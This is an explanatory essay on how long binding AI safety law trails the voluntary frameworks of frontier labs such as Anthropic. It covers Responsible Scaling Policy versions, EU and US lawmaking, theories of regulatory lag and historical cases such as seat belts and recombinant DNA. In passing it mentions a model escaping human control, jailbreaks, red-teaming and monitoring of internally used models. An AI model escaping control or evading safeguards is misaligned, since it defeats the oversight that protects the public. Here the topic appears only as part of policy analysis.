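# The delay between AI labs' own safety measures and government rules

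## How an AI lab adopts a safety rule and how a government does

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. The best-known frontier labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies have published safety rules for themselves, aimed at the worst harms their models might cause, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The rules are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that are not themselves legally enforceable. The European Union and several US states have since passed binding measures, backed by legal penalties, that require some of the same practices. The lag is the time between a lab's promise and the legal duty. Its length depends partly on how labs and governments make rules and partly on which dates one compares.

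### Safety work inside a lab

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and cheaply retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) therefore distinguished deployment risks, which come from people using the model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing it. For example, a thief might copy the weights, or the model might escape human control during internal use.

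To measure these risks, labs run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A model trained to refuse such requests may still be able to fulfil them, so questioning the finished model is not enough. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to count any dangerous ability that someone could bring out with extra training costing less than 1% as much as the original training. Test results can be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that it is high either. Anthropic also supported a longer trial in a physical laboratory, but such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they finish.

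Safeguards limit what users can get from a model. In October 2024 Anthropic described a plan with four layers: checks on who gets access, classifiers (smaller AI models that scan requests and answers in real time), slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for patching newly found jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around the other layers. Labs test safeguards by attacking them, which they call red-teaming. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished an automated red-teaming system in October 2026, after comparing it with the bounties it had paid outsiders for finding jailbreaks between April and September.

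Weight security is more ordinary work, similar to what a bank or a defence contractor does. Anthropic's 2024 plan included temporary access that needs a colleague's approval, decoy files of fake weights to catch intruders, and sweeps of its offices for listening devices. The company later worked hard to limit how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a file as large as the weights.

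Labs publish part of this in a system card, which accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safeguards. Anthropic now also issues a report every three to six months on the combined risk from its models. The August report, *Risk Report* (2026), describes at length how the company monitors its models when its own staff use them.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards follow if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026.

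Under the original policy's "if-then" structure, if a model reached a certain level of ability, the company had to have certain protections in place before going on. Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A chess program would be ASL-1. Anthropic put its 2023 models at ASL-2, meaning that they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and act on their own. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

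The "if" half relied on a testing schedule. Anthropic had to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power needed to reach the same ability without better training methods), and also every three months. It aimed for the tests to trigger at a sixfold margin below the level of real concern. Because that margin was wider than the gap between tests, a test should have caught a model in training before it became dangerous.

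If a test triggered and Anthropic had already built the next level's containment measures, it could switch them on and continue training. Otherwise, it had to stop training and study the model. If the test had been too cautious, the company had to write a better one and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic could not resume training until it had built the measures. If the model had already passed that level, the company had to lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff had to consider deleting them.

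Anthropic first moved up a level in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's later rewriting, writes in a personal post that the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and that more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high (Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). A company can choose to act on that kind of doubt, but a legislator usually needs stronger evidence to win a majority for a new legal duty.

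Karnofsky also recalls that one aim of such policies in 2023 was for companies to try out practices that regulation might later require. Some of the lag was therefore intended. Governments also influenced company policies. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that it had drawn on government proposals then emerging in the UK, the EU and the US, and that its ASL-2 measures overlapped with commitments it had made to the White House that July.

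### Who approves a change, and how often

Anthropic's board of directors approved the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and reserved the right to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors (Anthropic (2023)). The procedure is much the same today under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the trust. Nobody outside has a vote. The company must publish the new text with a record of the differences, but it can wait until the day the change takes effect.

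| Version | In effect from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible tests and safeguards; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower definition of the insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
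| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The trust may request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Five changes, including the scope of risk reports and disclosure of redactions |

Version 3.0 was the largest change and, among other things, dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Four more versions followed within 134 days, most of them with small corrections. Version 3.4 was still current in early December 2026, according to Anthropic.

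A procedure this light makes it easy to relax a rule as well as repair one. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic completed one round of evaluations three days late. It disclosed the lapse, judged that it had posed minimal risk, and in version 2.0 lengthened the interval from three months to six because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed testing. The change may well have been right, but Anthropic judged its own lapse and extended its own deadline, whereas a company that misses a statutory deadline has to persuade a regulator or a court.

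The dates in the table also make the company look quicker than it was, because they leave out the time spent drafting. Karnofsky had pushed for the changes in version 3.0 for about a year before they appeared. A bill's public record starts when a legislator introduces it, often long before anyone knows whether it will pass, but a company usually doesn't publish a policy until the decision is final.

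Companies also adopt some measures without going through a framework. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also lists five principles for a possible law on frontier AI, including testing and auditing, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei calls these an early outline. The pause was already in effect when he announced it, but the principles still needed a legislative sponsor.

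### How a binding measure takes effect

A US federal statute begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill. The bill goes to a committee, which may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber. Most bills go no further because the committee never takes them up. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and in the Senate it normally takes 60 of the 100 members to end debate and reach a vote. The president signs the bill or vetoes it, and a two-thirds majority in each chamber can override a veto. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and their sponsors have to start again. State legislatures work in broadly the same way, with a governor in the president's place. California used this process to pass SB 53, which has required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026.

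Legislators often set a law to take effect some time after it is signed, so that companies can prepare, and they may leave the details to an agency. The agency then has to make a rule, normally under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a draft, invites written comments from anyone (30 to 60 days is common), considers them, and publishes a final text with its reasons, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Companies can challenge the rule in court, and a judge may strike it down if the agency ignored an important objection. This process takes time, but it gives outsiders the right to see the draft and object before the rule applies, which a lab's procedure does not.

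An executive order is much faster because the president can sign it without a vote in the legislature, and it can take effect immediately. However, it mainly directs federal agencies, and it can put duties on private companies only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power. A later president can also revoke it without the new legislation needed to repeal a statute. On 30 October 2023, six weeks after Anthropic published its policy, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest new models to report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

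In the European Union, the European Commission proposes a regulation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then amend it and must agree on one text. A regulation binds companies in every member state without further national laws. Large regulations often apply in phases. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its first bans on particular uses applied only from February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models only from 2 August 2025. The Act as adopted delayed the Commission's power to fine those providers by another year and gave them until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

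### Four dates, and why the choice matters

A lab's practice becomes a legal duty in four steps: the lab first adopts it publicly, the first bill that would require it is introduced, a law is enacted, and the law's duties begin to apply. Lag means the time from the first step to the last, unless the text names another end point. Comparing the AI Act with Anthropic's policy shows roughly how much the lag depends on the end point chosen.

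| Date | Event | Distance from Anthropic's adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's adoption | 19 September 2023 | – |
| First bill | 21 April 2021 (Commission's proposal) | 29 months earlier |
| Enactment | 13 June 2024 | 9 months later |
| Duties apply | 2 August 2025 | 22 months later |

The delay between Anthropic's policy and the European law is nine months if measured to the law's enactment and nearly two years if measured to when its duties began to apply. Measured by the date of the first bill, Europe was ahead of the company. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, but in June 2023, three months before Anthropic's policy, the Parliament voted for a version that did. On this count, European legislators had taken up the subject before the first lab framework existed, and the delay came from agreeing on the law and phasing it in.

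The starting date is also debatable. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the policy as "proposed" in September 2023 and "enacted" on 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 took effect. Counting from the later date cuts the European lag from 22 months to less than ten and means the AI Act was enacted four months before the policy. The lag also depends on which company is chosen. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, while the law came first for any developer that had no framework when a law began to require one.

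The length of the delay also depends on which practice is measured. Anthropic was publishing model cards, an earlier name for system cards, before it had a framework, so the delay for that practice starts earlier. A law that requires companies to publish a framework covers only part of what Anthropic promised in 2023. It does not by itself require anyone to stop training a model when a test result reaches the trigger level, so the end date for that promise has to come from a different law, if there is one.

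The date of the first bill shows how quickly legislators noticed a problem, and the date of enactment shows how long they took to agree. The date the law's duties take effect shows how long the public had only the company's word to rely on.

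## Theories of why law trails technology

Scholars were explaining why law trails technology decades before Anthropic published the first safety framework. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, argued in 1980 that by the time governments know enough about a technology to regulate it, they can do too little about it. Legal scholars have since written about the "pacing problem", the claim that technology changes faster than law, and they mostly blame slow legislatures, agencies and courts. Economists have asked how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous, and whether companies regulate themselves to prevent stricter laws.

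### Collingridge's dilemma

People can prevent a technology's harms only if they know about them and can change the technology. Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

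*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but change is hard because so many other things depend on the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Published model weights are a more extreme case because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

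Collingridge had little hope that forecasting would improve. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that they can find mistakes quickly and cheaply and fix them before they do much damage. He also advised keeping several technical options open, which is easier with many small installations than with a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with this advice. For example, Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, reads the dilemma as an implicit case for controlling technologies early, before they spread. But Collingridge's advice was as much about how easily people can reverse a decision as about when they make it.

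Croy objects that correctability costs money, because someone has to pay for monitoring and repairs. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution any better than they could have predicted the pollution itself. Deciding how much correctability to buy therefore requires some of the forecasting that Collingridge had ruled out. Croy concluded that prediction is a matter of degree. In 1990, for instance, people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of petrol cars. This seems true of frontier AI too. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests, for example, give legislators partial knowledge.

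### The pacing problem

Larry Downes, a consultant and business writer with legal training, wrote the best-known statement of the pacing problem: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Selby's (2010) review of Downes's 2009 book, *The Laws of Disruption*, traces the idea to a 1998 book, though the line is often dated to the 2009 one. Downes distrusts regulation and, according to Thierer, considers the gap more a benefit than a problem. Selby found the book's description of the problem clear but its remedies oversimplified.

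Marchant (2011) argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technology is speeding up while the institutions that might oversee it are, if anything, slowing down. Legislators can deal with only a few issues each session and often take one up only after a crisis. Agencies must produce more and more analysis to satisfy statutes and survive lawsuits, a problem scholars call the "ossification" of rulemaking. Courts follow precedent, and a case can take years.

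Marchant also argues that existing laws go out of date, because legislators often write a statute as if the science will not change and then leave it unrevised for decades. In 1958, for example, the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses. Courts still would not let agencies exempt trivial risks, and Congress did not update the ban until 1996.

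The evidence for the general claim is weaker than these examples suggest. Marchant relies heavily on individual cases and on experts' complaints that law has fallen behind, and acknowledges that scholars dispute how much rulemaking has slowed. The evidence that technology is speeding up consists of counts such as transistors on a chip, DNA sequences in a database and patent applications, and most of the growth in these counts requires no new rules. Exponential change in chips and incremental change in law also have no common unit for comparison.

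*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper about robots that run on general AI models, makes the claim easier to test by dividing the delay into three parts: the time a government takes to see what is happening, the time it takes to respond, and the time help takes to reach the people affected. The delay ends with an enforceable duty, a formal regulatory review or money paid out, not with a public statement or an early consultation.

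### How fast to adopt a risky technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched will not be able to switch back, and the damage will be larger the more capable the technology has become.

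Nobody in the model knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year is mildly good news. Let μ be the current probability that there will ever be a disaster, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if there is one. The probability then falls over time according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In one numerical example, the probability that the technology can cause a disaster (μ) starts at 20%. If it can, the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, so the yearly rate (λ) is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%. A sector should switch to the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on μ, λ, the chance that the switch is irreversible, and the size of the damage. The sectors that could do the least harm should therefore switch first, and the rest should follow as confidence in the technology grows.

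A faster-improving technology should often be adopted more slowly. Damage grows with capability, so faster improvement would make a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses little by comparison. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. This holds only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. When the damage is small, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

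Companies in the model switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector. If that is impractical, it could let low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and make the most dangerous ones wait until a set date, a policy that Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox. They add that governments should update such rules as the technology improves and evidence comes in.

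In this model, the value of learning is a reason to delay the technology, although people sometimes use it to argue for delaying legislation. A strict rule comes first, putting dangerous uses on hold while society learns, and is loosened later. If legislators wait and companies do not, society may learn just as much, but the dangerous uses will already be spreading.

The model does not explain why legislators are slow. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favour trying the technology in a few sectors. They also acknowledge that faster adoption could be right if regulation can prevent misuse.

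*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to frontier AI. It models a regulator that wants to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe and also to limit the delay to AI development to 12 months so that a rival cannot catch up. Whether the regulator can do both depends on how much protection safety research produces. Nobody has measured this, and the regulator has to write the rule before it finds out. In Gan's main scenario, which draws on a forecasting group's judgments, the regulator can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

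### Companies that regulate themselves first

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, note that the people who would benefit from a law have to inform themselves, organise and campaign to get it passed, which takes money and effort. If companies voluntarily give them enough of what they want, campaigning for the rest may not be worth it.

Suppose a law would be worth 25 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 10. The public would campaign and end up 15 ahead. But if the companies first adopt voluntary measures worth 16, the law would add only 9, less than the campaign would cost, so nobody starts one. Forestalling the law leaves the public slightly better off, with 16 rather than 15, and the companies avoid a stricter rule.

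The three economists found that US companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by membership of conservation groups. This supports the idea that companies restrain themselves under threat, but it doesn't show that their restraint prevented a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, provides more direct evidence. In its experiments, voters, activists and government officials were all less inclined to seek strict environmental rules when companies had joined fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The experiments measured people's demand for regulation, though, and a bill can pass or fail for many other reasons.

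The good outcome in the example depends on the public being able to judge what the voluntary measures are worth, and on the measures lasting. If companies withdraw them after the campaign for a law has ended, the public has neither the measures nor the law. AI safety frameworks carry this risk, as Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause shows. But Karnofsky recalls that labs meant their early policies partly as trials for later regulation, which suggests the opposite effect, that voluntary rules make laws easier to write. A company can want both to forestall regulation and to prepare for it, and its lobbying is better evidence of which aim prevails than its own statements are.

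### Acting early or waiting: an example

Suppose a technology causes harm worth 30 in each of two periods, and a rule to prevent it costs 10. A rule written now has a 0.4 chance of targeting the real risk. After a period of learning, the chance rises to 0.9. A rule that targets the real risk prevents all the harm while it is in force, and any other rule prevents none. The legislature can also write a rule now and revise it after the first period for a further 5.

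| Choice | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule now | 0.4 × 60 = 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Wait, then write a rule | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 10 | 17 |
| Rule now, revised later | 0.4 × 30 + 0.9 × 30 = 39 | 15 | 24 |

Waiting does slightly better than a fixed rule, but it would do worse if the early rule had more than a 0.45 chance of success. The revisable rule does better than both because it prevents some harm in the first period and the legislature can still use what it learns. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to avoid rules that are hard to change, but not necessarily a reason to wait.

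This advantage depends on someone revising the early rule. If the chance of that is *q*, the early rule is worth 14 + 10*q*, which is better than waiting only if *q* is above 0.3. It is not safe to assume that *q* is that high. Marchant noted that every US environmental statute was past the date by which Congress was supposed to renew it. A sunset clause forces the legislature to decide whether to keep a law, because the law expires unless it is renewed. Scheduled reviews are a milder option. California built them into its 1990 mandate for zero-emission cars. The reviews led to repeated delays and considerable uncertainty for manufacturers, but they also let regulators adjust the mandate when their expectations about the technology changed.

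Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early. Suppose any harm in the first period also causes a further 30 in damage that no later rule can undo. The fixed rule is now worth 26, the revisable rule 36 and waiting 17, so waiting has become the worst choice. Rules can also do irreversible damage, for example by ending research that would have led to a medicine, and this would favour waiting. The numbers are invented, and for a real AI bill the 0.4 would probably be the hardest to estimate.

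### What a two-year delay means at the current pace

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double nearly seven times during a two-year legislative process, becoming about a hundred times longer. Even a 60-day comment period on a draft regulation lasts more than half the doubling time. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so a hundredfold increase would bring them to about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

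This does not mean that AI would be a hundred times more dangerous, partly because the trend may not last two years. The tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, whereas most real jobs depend on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with a project, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Progress is less impressive where a computer can't check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics and warned that it might not extend to other work.

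More fundamentally, the calculation could overstate or understate the change in risk, which depends on what a model can do, who can use it, what safeguards surround it and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A model might become able to give serious help with a biological weapon during a single doubling, and the next six might add little to that danger. Or it might improve a hundredfold at software tasks that are mostly harmless.

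In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that a technology affects society when people build products with it and organisations adopt them, which takes much longer than improving the underlying models. On this view, legislators have more time than the METR trend suggests. The argument is more convincing for effects on jobs and productivity than for misuse, because an attacker with access to a capable model does not need to wait for an industry to adopt it.

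The calculation is most useful for showing how quickly evidence becomes outdated. If a bill takes two years to pass, the models that witnesses described at its first hearing will be long out of date. A statute that lists specific tests will probably become outdated too, so a requirement that developers test for current dangers and publish the results has a better chance of remaining useful.

### Objections to the idea that law lags

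A common objection is that existing law already covers most new technology and so has nothing to catch up on. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. Law can even come before the technology. According to the blog post *Distinguishing law and behavioral change* (2006), the first case about harm to an embryo arose from events in 1973, about five years before the birth of the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation. The legal scholar Fairfield calls law a social technology that people can redesign to keep up.

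The objection is right that existing law applies to AI companies even without an AI statute. But a law against murder punishes people after a death. It does not require a company to test a model beforehand or tell anyone the results. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Bennett Moses also identified four legal problems that technological change can cause. A new danger may need a new restriction, people may not know how an old rule applies, the rule may cover too much or too little, or it may have lost its purpose. Duties to publish safety frameworks and report on tests belong mainly to the first group, so it makes sense to ask how long the public waited for them.

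Another objection is that talk of "lag" assumes nobody controls how technology develops, a belief scholars call technological determinism. You On AI Field Guide's *The Law-Lag Narrative* attributes a version of this objection to Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and society. Patent law shaped industrial invention, and data law, intellectual property and export controls shaped AI long before the public debate about chatbots. People who believe that law must always trail technology may also stop expecting better from their governments. Thierer's reply is a "soft" determinism, in which technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure. The labs' conduct supports at least the second half of that view, since a company that can pause a release is controlling how its technology develops. One can still measure the months between a promise and a legal duty without assuming that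 the delay was inevitable.

The strongest practical objection to early rules is that they entrench mistakes. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that from the printing press to ChatGPT, new technologies have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws protect established companies, discourage experiments and replace durable legal principles with brittle special rules. In the worked example, an early rule would then lower the revised rule's chance of success, perhaps because companies that have paid to comply resist any change. Acting early would still be better than waiting as long as that chance stayed above two-thirds. Delay also entrenches mistakes, as Collingridge pointed out, because people build their businesses and habits around the unregulated technology. Dickinson's argument is therefore strongest against detailed rules that the legislature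 is unlikely to revisit.

### What each theory predicts

A long lag is consistent with all of these theories, so its length alone cannot show which is right. Better evidence would come from which stages of the process took longest and how demand for a law changed after the labs made their promises.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Collingridge's dilemma | Most of the delay comes before the first serious bill, while the harm is uncertain. Changes become harder to make as use spreads. | Legislators act on forecasts, before much harm has occurred. |
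| Pacing problem | Most of the delay comes between the first bill and the day its duties apply. The law is out of date when it arrives. | The same institutions act quickly once a majority agrees. |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Without regulation, companies release models too early, especially where other people would bear the damage. | Companies hold back just as much when the damage would fall on others. |
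| Maxwell and colleagues | Companies promise more when a law threatens. Their promises reduce demand for it, most of all when the whole industry joins. | Demand for a law grows after the promises, or the law simply copies them. |

The EU's AI Act fits Collingridge's prediction poorly, because European legislators turned to general-purpose models before the first lab framework existed. It fits the pacing problem better, since most of the delay came afterwards.

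## How long older industries waited for binding rules

In older industries, we can trace a voluntary measure until it became law or legislators gave up on it. The American carmaker Nash offered seat belts in 1949, and Ford promoted them as an optional extra in 1955. Wisconsin required them in the front seats of new cars from the 1962 model year. Congress passed a national vehicle safety act in 1966 with no votes against it, and belts became compulsory in new cars nationwide in January 1968, about 18 years after Nash first sold them. By then most American manufacturers already fitted front belts as standard, so the federal rule mainly extended the practice to other seats and added shoulder straps. In late 1984, New York became the first state to require people to wear seat belts.

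Car companies had mixed feelings about safety rules, but the early aviation industry wanted them. The Aero Club of America, a private association, began issuing voluntary pilot's licences in 1911. After the First World War, manufacturers and insurers asked for federal licensing because crashes by badly trained pilots in worn-out aircraft were frightening away passengers and investors. Bills reached Congress from 1919. The Senate passed one in 1922, but the House did not. Legislators disagreed about whether the federal government had the power to regulate flights within a state, and whether civil and military aviation should share a department. The Air Commerce Act became law in May 1926, and its first regulations took effect at the end of that year. Aviation, which some people now propose as a model for regulating AI, took about seven years to get from the first bills to binding rules, even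 with the industry's support.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 molecular biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. On 27 February 1975 about 150 of them, meeting at Asilomar in California, agreed on how to resume (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, issued detailed guidelines 16 months later, on 23 June 1976. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH director, recalls that the voluntary agreements were by then already losing influence over scientists (*A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*).

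The guidelines were not regulations. The NIH could apply them to research it funded, and other federal research agencies agreed to do the same, but private companies had no general duty to follow them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed a binding ordinance in February 1977 with standards only slightly stricter than the guidelines, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The lag was therefore two years in Cambridge, but Congress never passed a law for the whole country. Its members introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978, and at first people expected one to pass soon, according to North Dakota State University's *The Recombinant DNA Debate*. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and supporters of a federal law disagreed about whether it should override state and local rules.

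Infection experts had meanwhile concluded that the weakened bacterium used in most of the experiments was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Congress may have lost interest because the guidelines seemed good enough, as the theory that self-regulation forestalls law predicts, or because the danger looked smaller. It is hard to tell which, because both happened within the same two years.

The guidelines also show how hard it can be to revise an early rule. Fredrickson writes that within six months they clearly needed changes, but the NIH had included no procedure for making them. The revised version, which exempted many experiments now considered harmless, took effect only in January 1979.

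### Disasters and stalled bills

Two major US drug laws of the twentieth century passed after a disaster, but in both cases a bill was already before Congress. The first version of the 1938 law dates from June 1933. The Senate passed versions in 1935 and March 1937, and the House passed its own in 1936, but the two chambers could not agree on which agency should regulate drug advertising. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. President Roosevelt signed the law about eight months later, in June 1938. The deaths sped up the bill and also led Congress to add a requirement that companies submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

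In April 1961 Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a drug bill that grew out of hearings on drug prices. A Senate committee removed much of its content in June 1962. On 15 July the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. Thousands of women abroad had taken it during pregnancy and given birth to babies with severe defects. The scandal gave the bill the votes it needed, and President Kennedy signed a strengthened version 87 days after the article appeared. Much of the bill still came from the debate that preceded the scandal. Its best-known provision, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked, had little to do with thalidomide's dangers.

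Offshore drilling followed a similar course, except that an agency made the rules instead of a legislature. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators to show that they had a complete system for managing safety. In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, published a voluntary version in 1993. It then resisted for years the government's efforts to make such systems compulsory, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, even though many operators in the Gulf of Mexico already used them in the North Sea. The Interior Department announced a compulsory system in September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

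In these cases, the same legislatures and agencies that had delayed acted within months once opposition weakened and, by then, they had a draft ready. This suggests that such institutions are not always slow. But a disaster does not always lead to rules this quickly. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of toxic coal ash. Federal regulators had earlier deferred to the utilities' voluntary plan for such waste, and they did not issue national rules until 2015.

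| Practice | Early voluntary step | Binding rule applies | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review of new drugs | 1905, American Medical Association | June 1938 | 33 years |
| Pilot's licences | 1911, Aero Club of America | December 1926 | About 15 years |
| Seat belts in new cars | 1949, Nash | January 1968 | About 18 years |
| Recombinant DNA precautions | February 1975, Asilomar | February 1977, Cambridge only | 2 years locally; no general federal law |
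| Offshore safety management | 1993, American Petroleum Institute | November 2011 | About 18 years |

The table shows that long waits are possible, that they can happen with or without the industry's support, and that a voluntary rule may never become a general law. Averaging the last column would be a mistake, because people remember these cases for their drama and forget voluntary measures that became law without a fight, as well as accidents after which legislators did nothing. The choice of starting date matters here too, since counting from Ford's campaign instead of Nash's first belts would cut six years from the seat belt figure.

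### A systematic measurement

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers a whole category of rules, so its averages don't depend on a few famous cases. It examines all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work, completed between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months. The quickest took 15 months, and a rule on scaffolds took about 19 years. On average, 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal.

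GAO counted from the date OSHA publicly announced that it was working on a standard to the date it published the final text. This leaves out any years in which employers or scientists knew about a danger before OSHA took it up, and the time companies had to comply after publication. It also leaves out unfinished rules, such as one on silica dust that OSHA had been working on since 1997. The figures therefore measure how long an agency takes to write a rule, and the full lag behind the best employers was probably longer.

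Experts and officials blamed the delays mainly on procedural requirements added since 1980, changes of priority under new leaders, and an unusually strict standard of review in the courts. In the late 1990s, for example, OSHA put nearly 50 full-time staff on a rule about repetitive strain and similar injuries, which delayed several other rules. Congress then cancelled the finished rule. These explanations rest largely on interviews. In Safety+Health's *A delayed process*, a GAO official said nobody had documented why the scaffold rule took so long.

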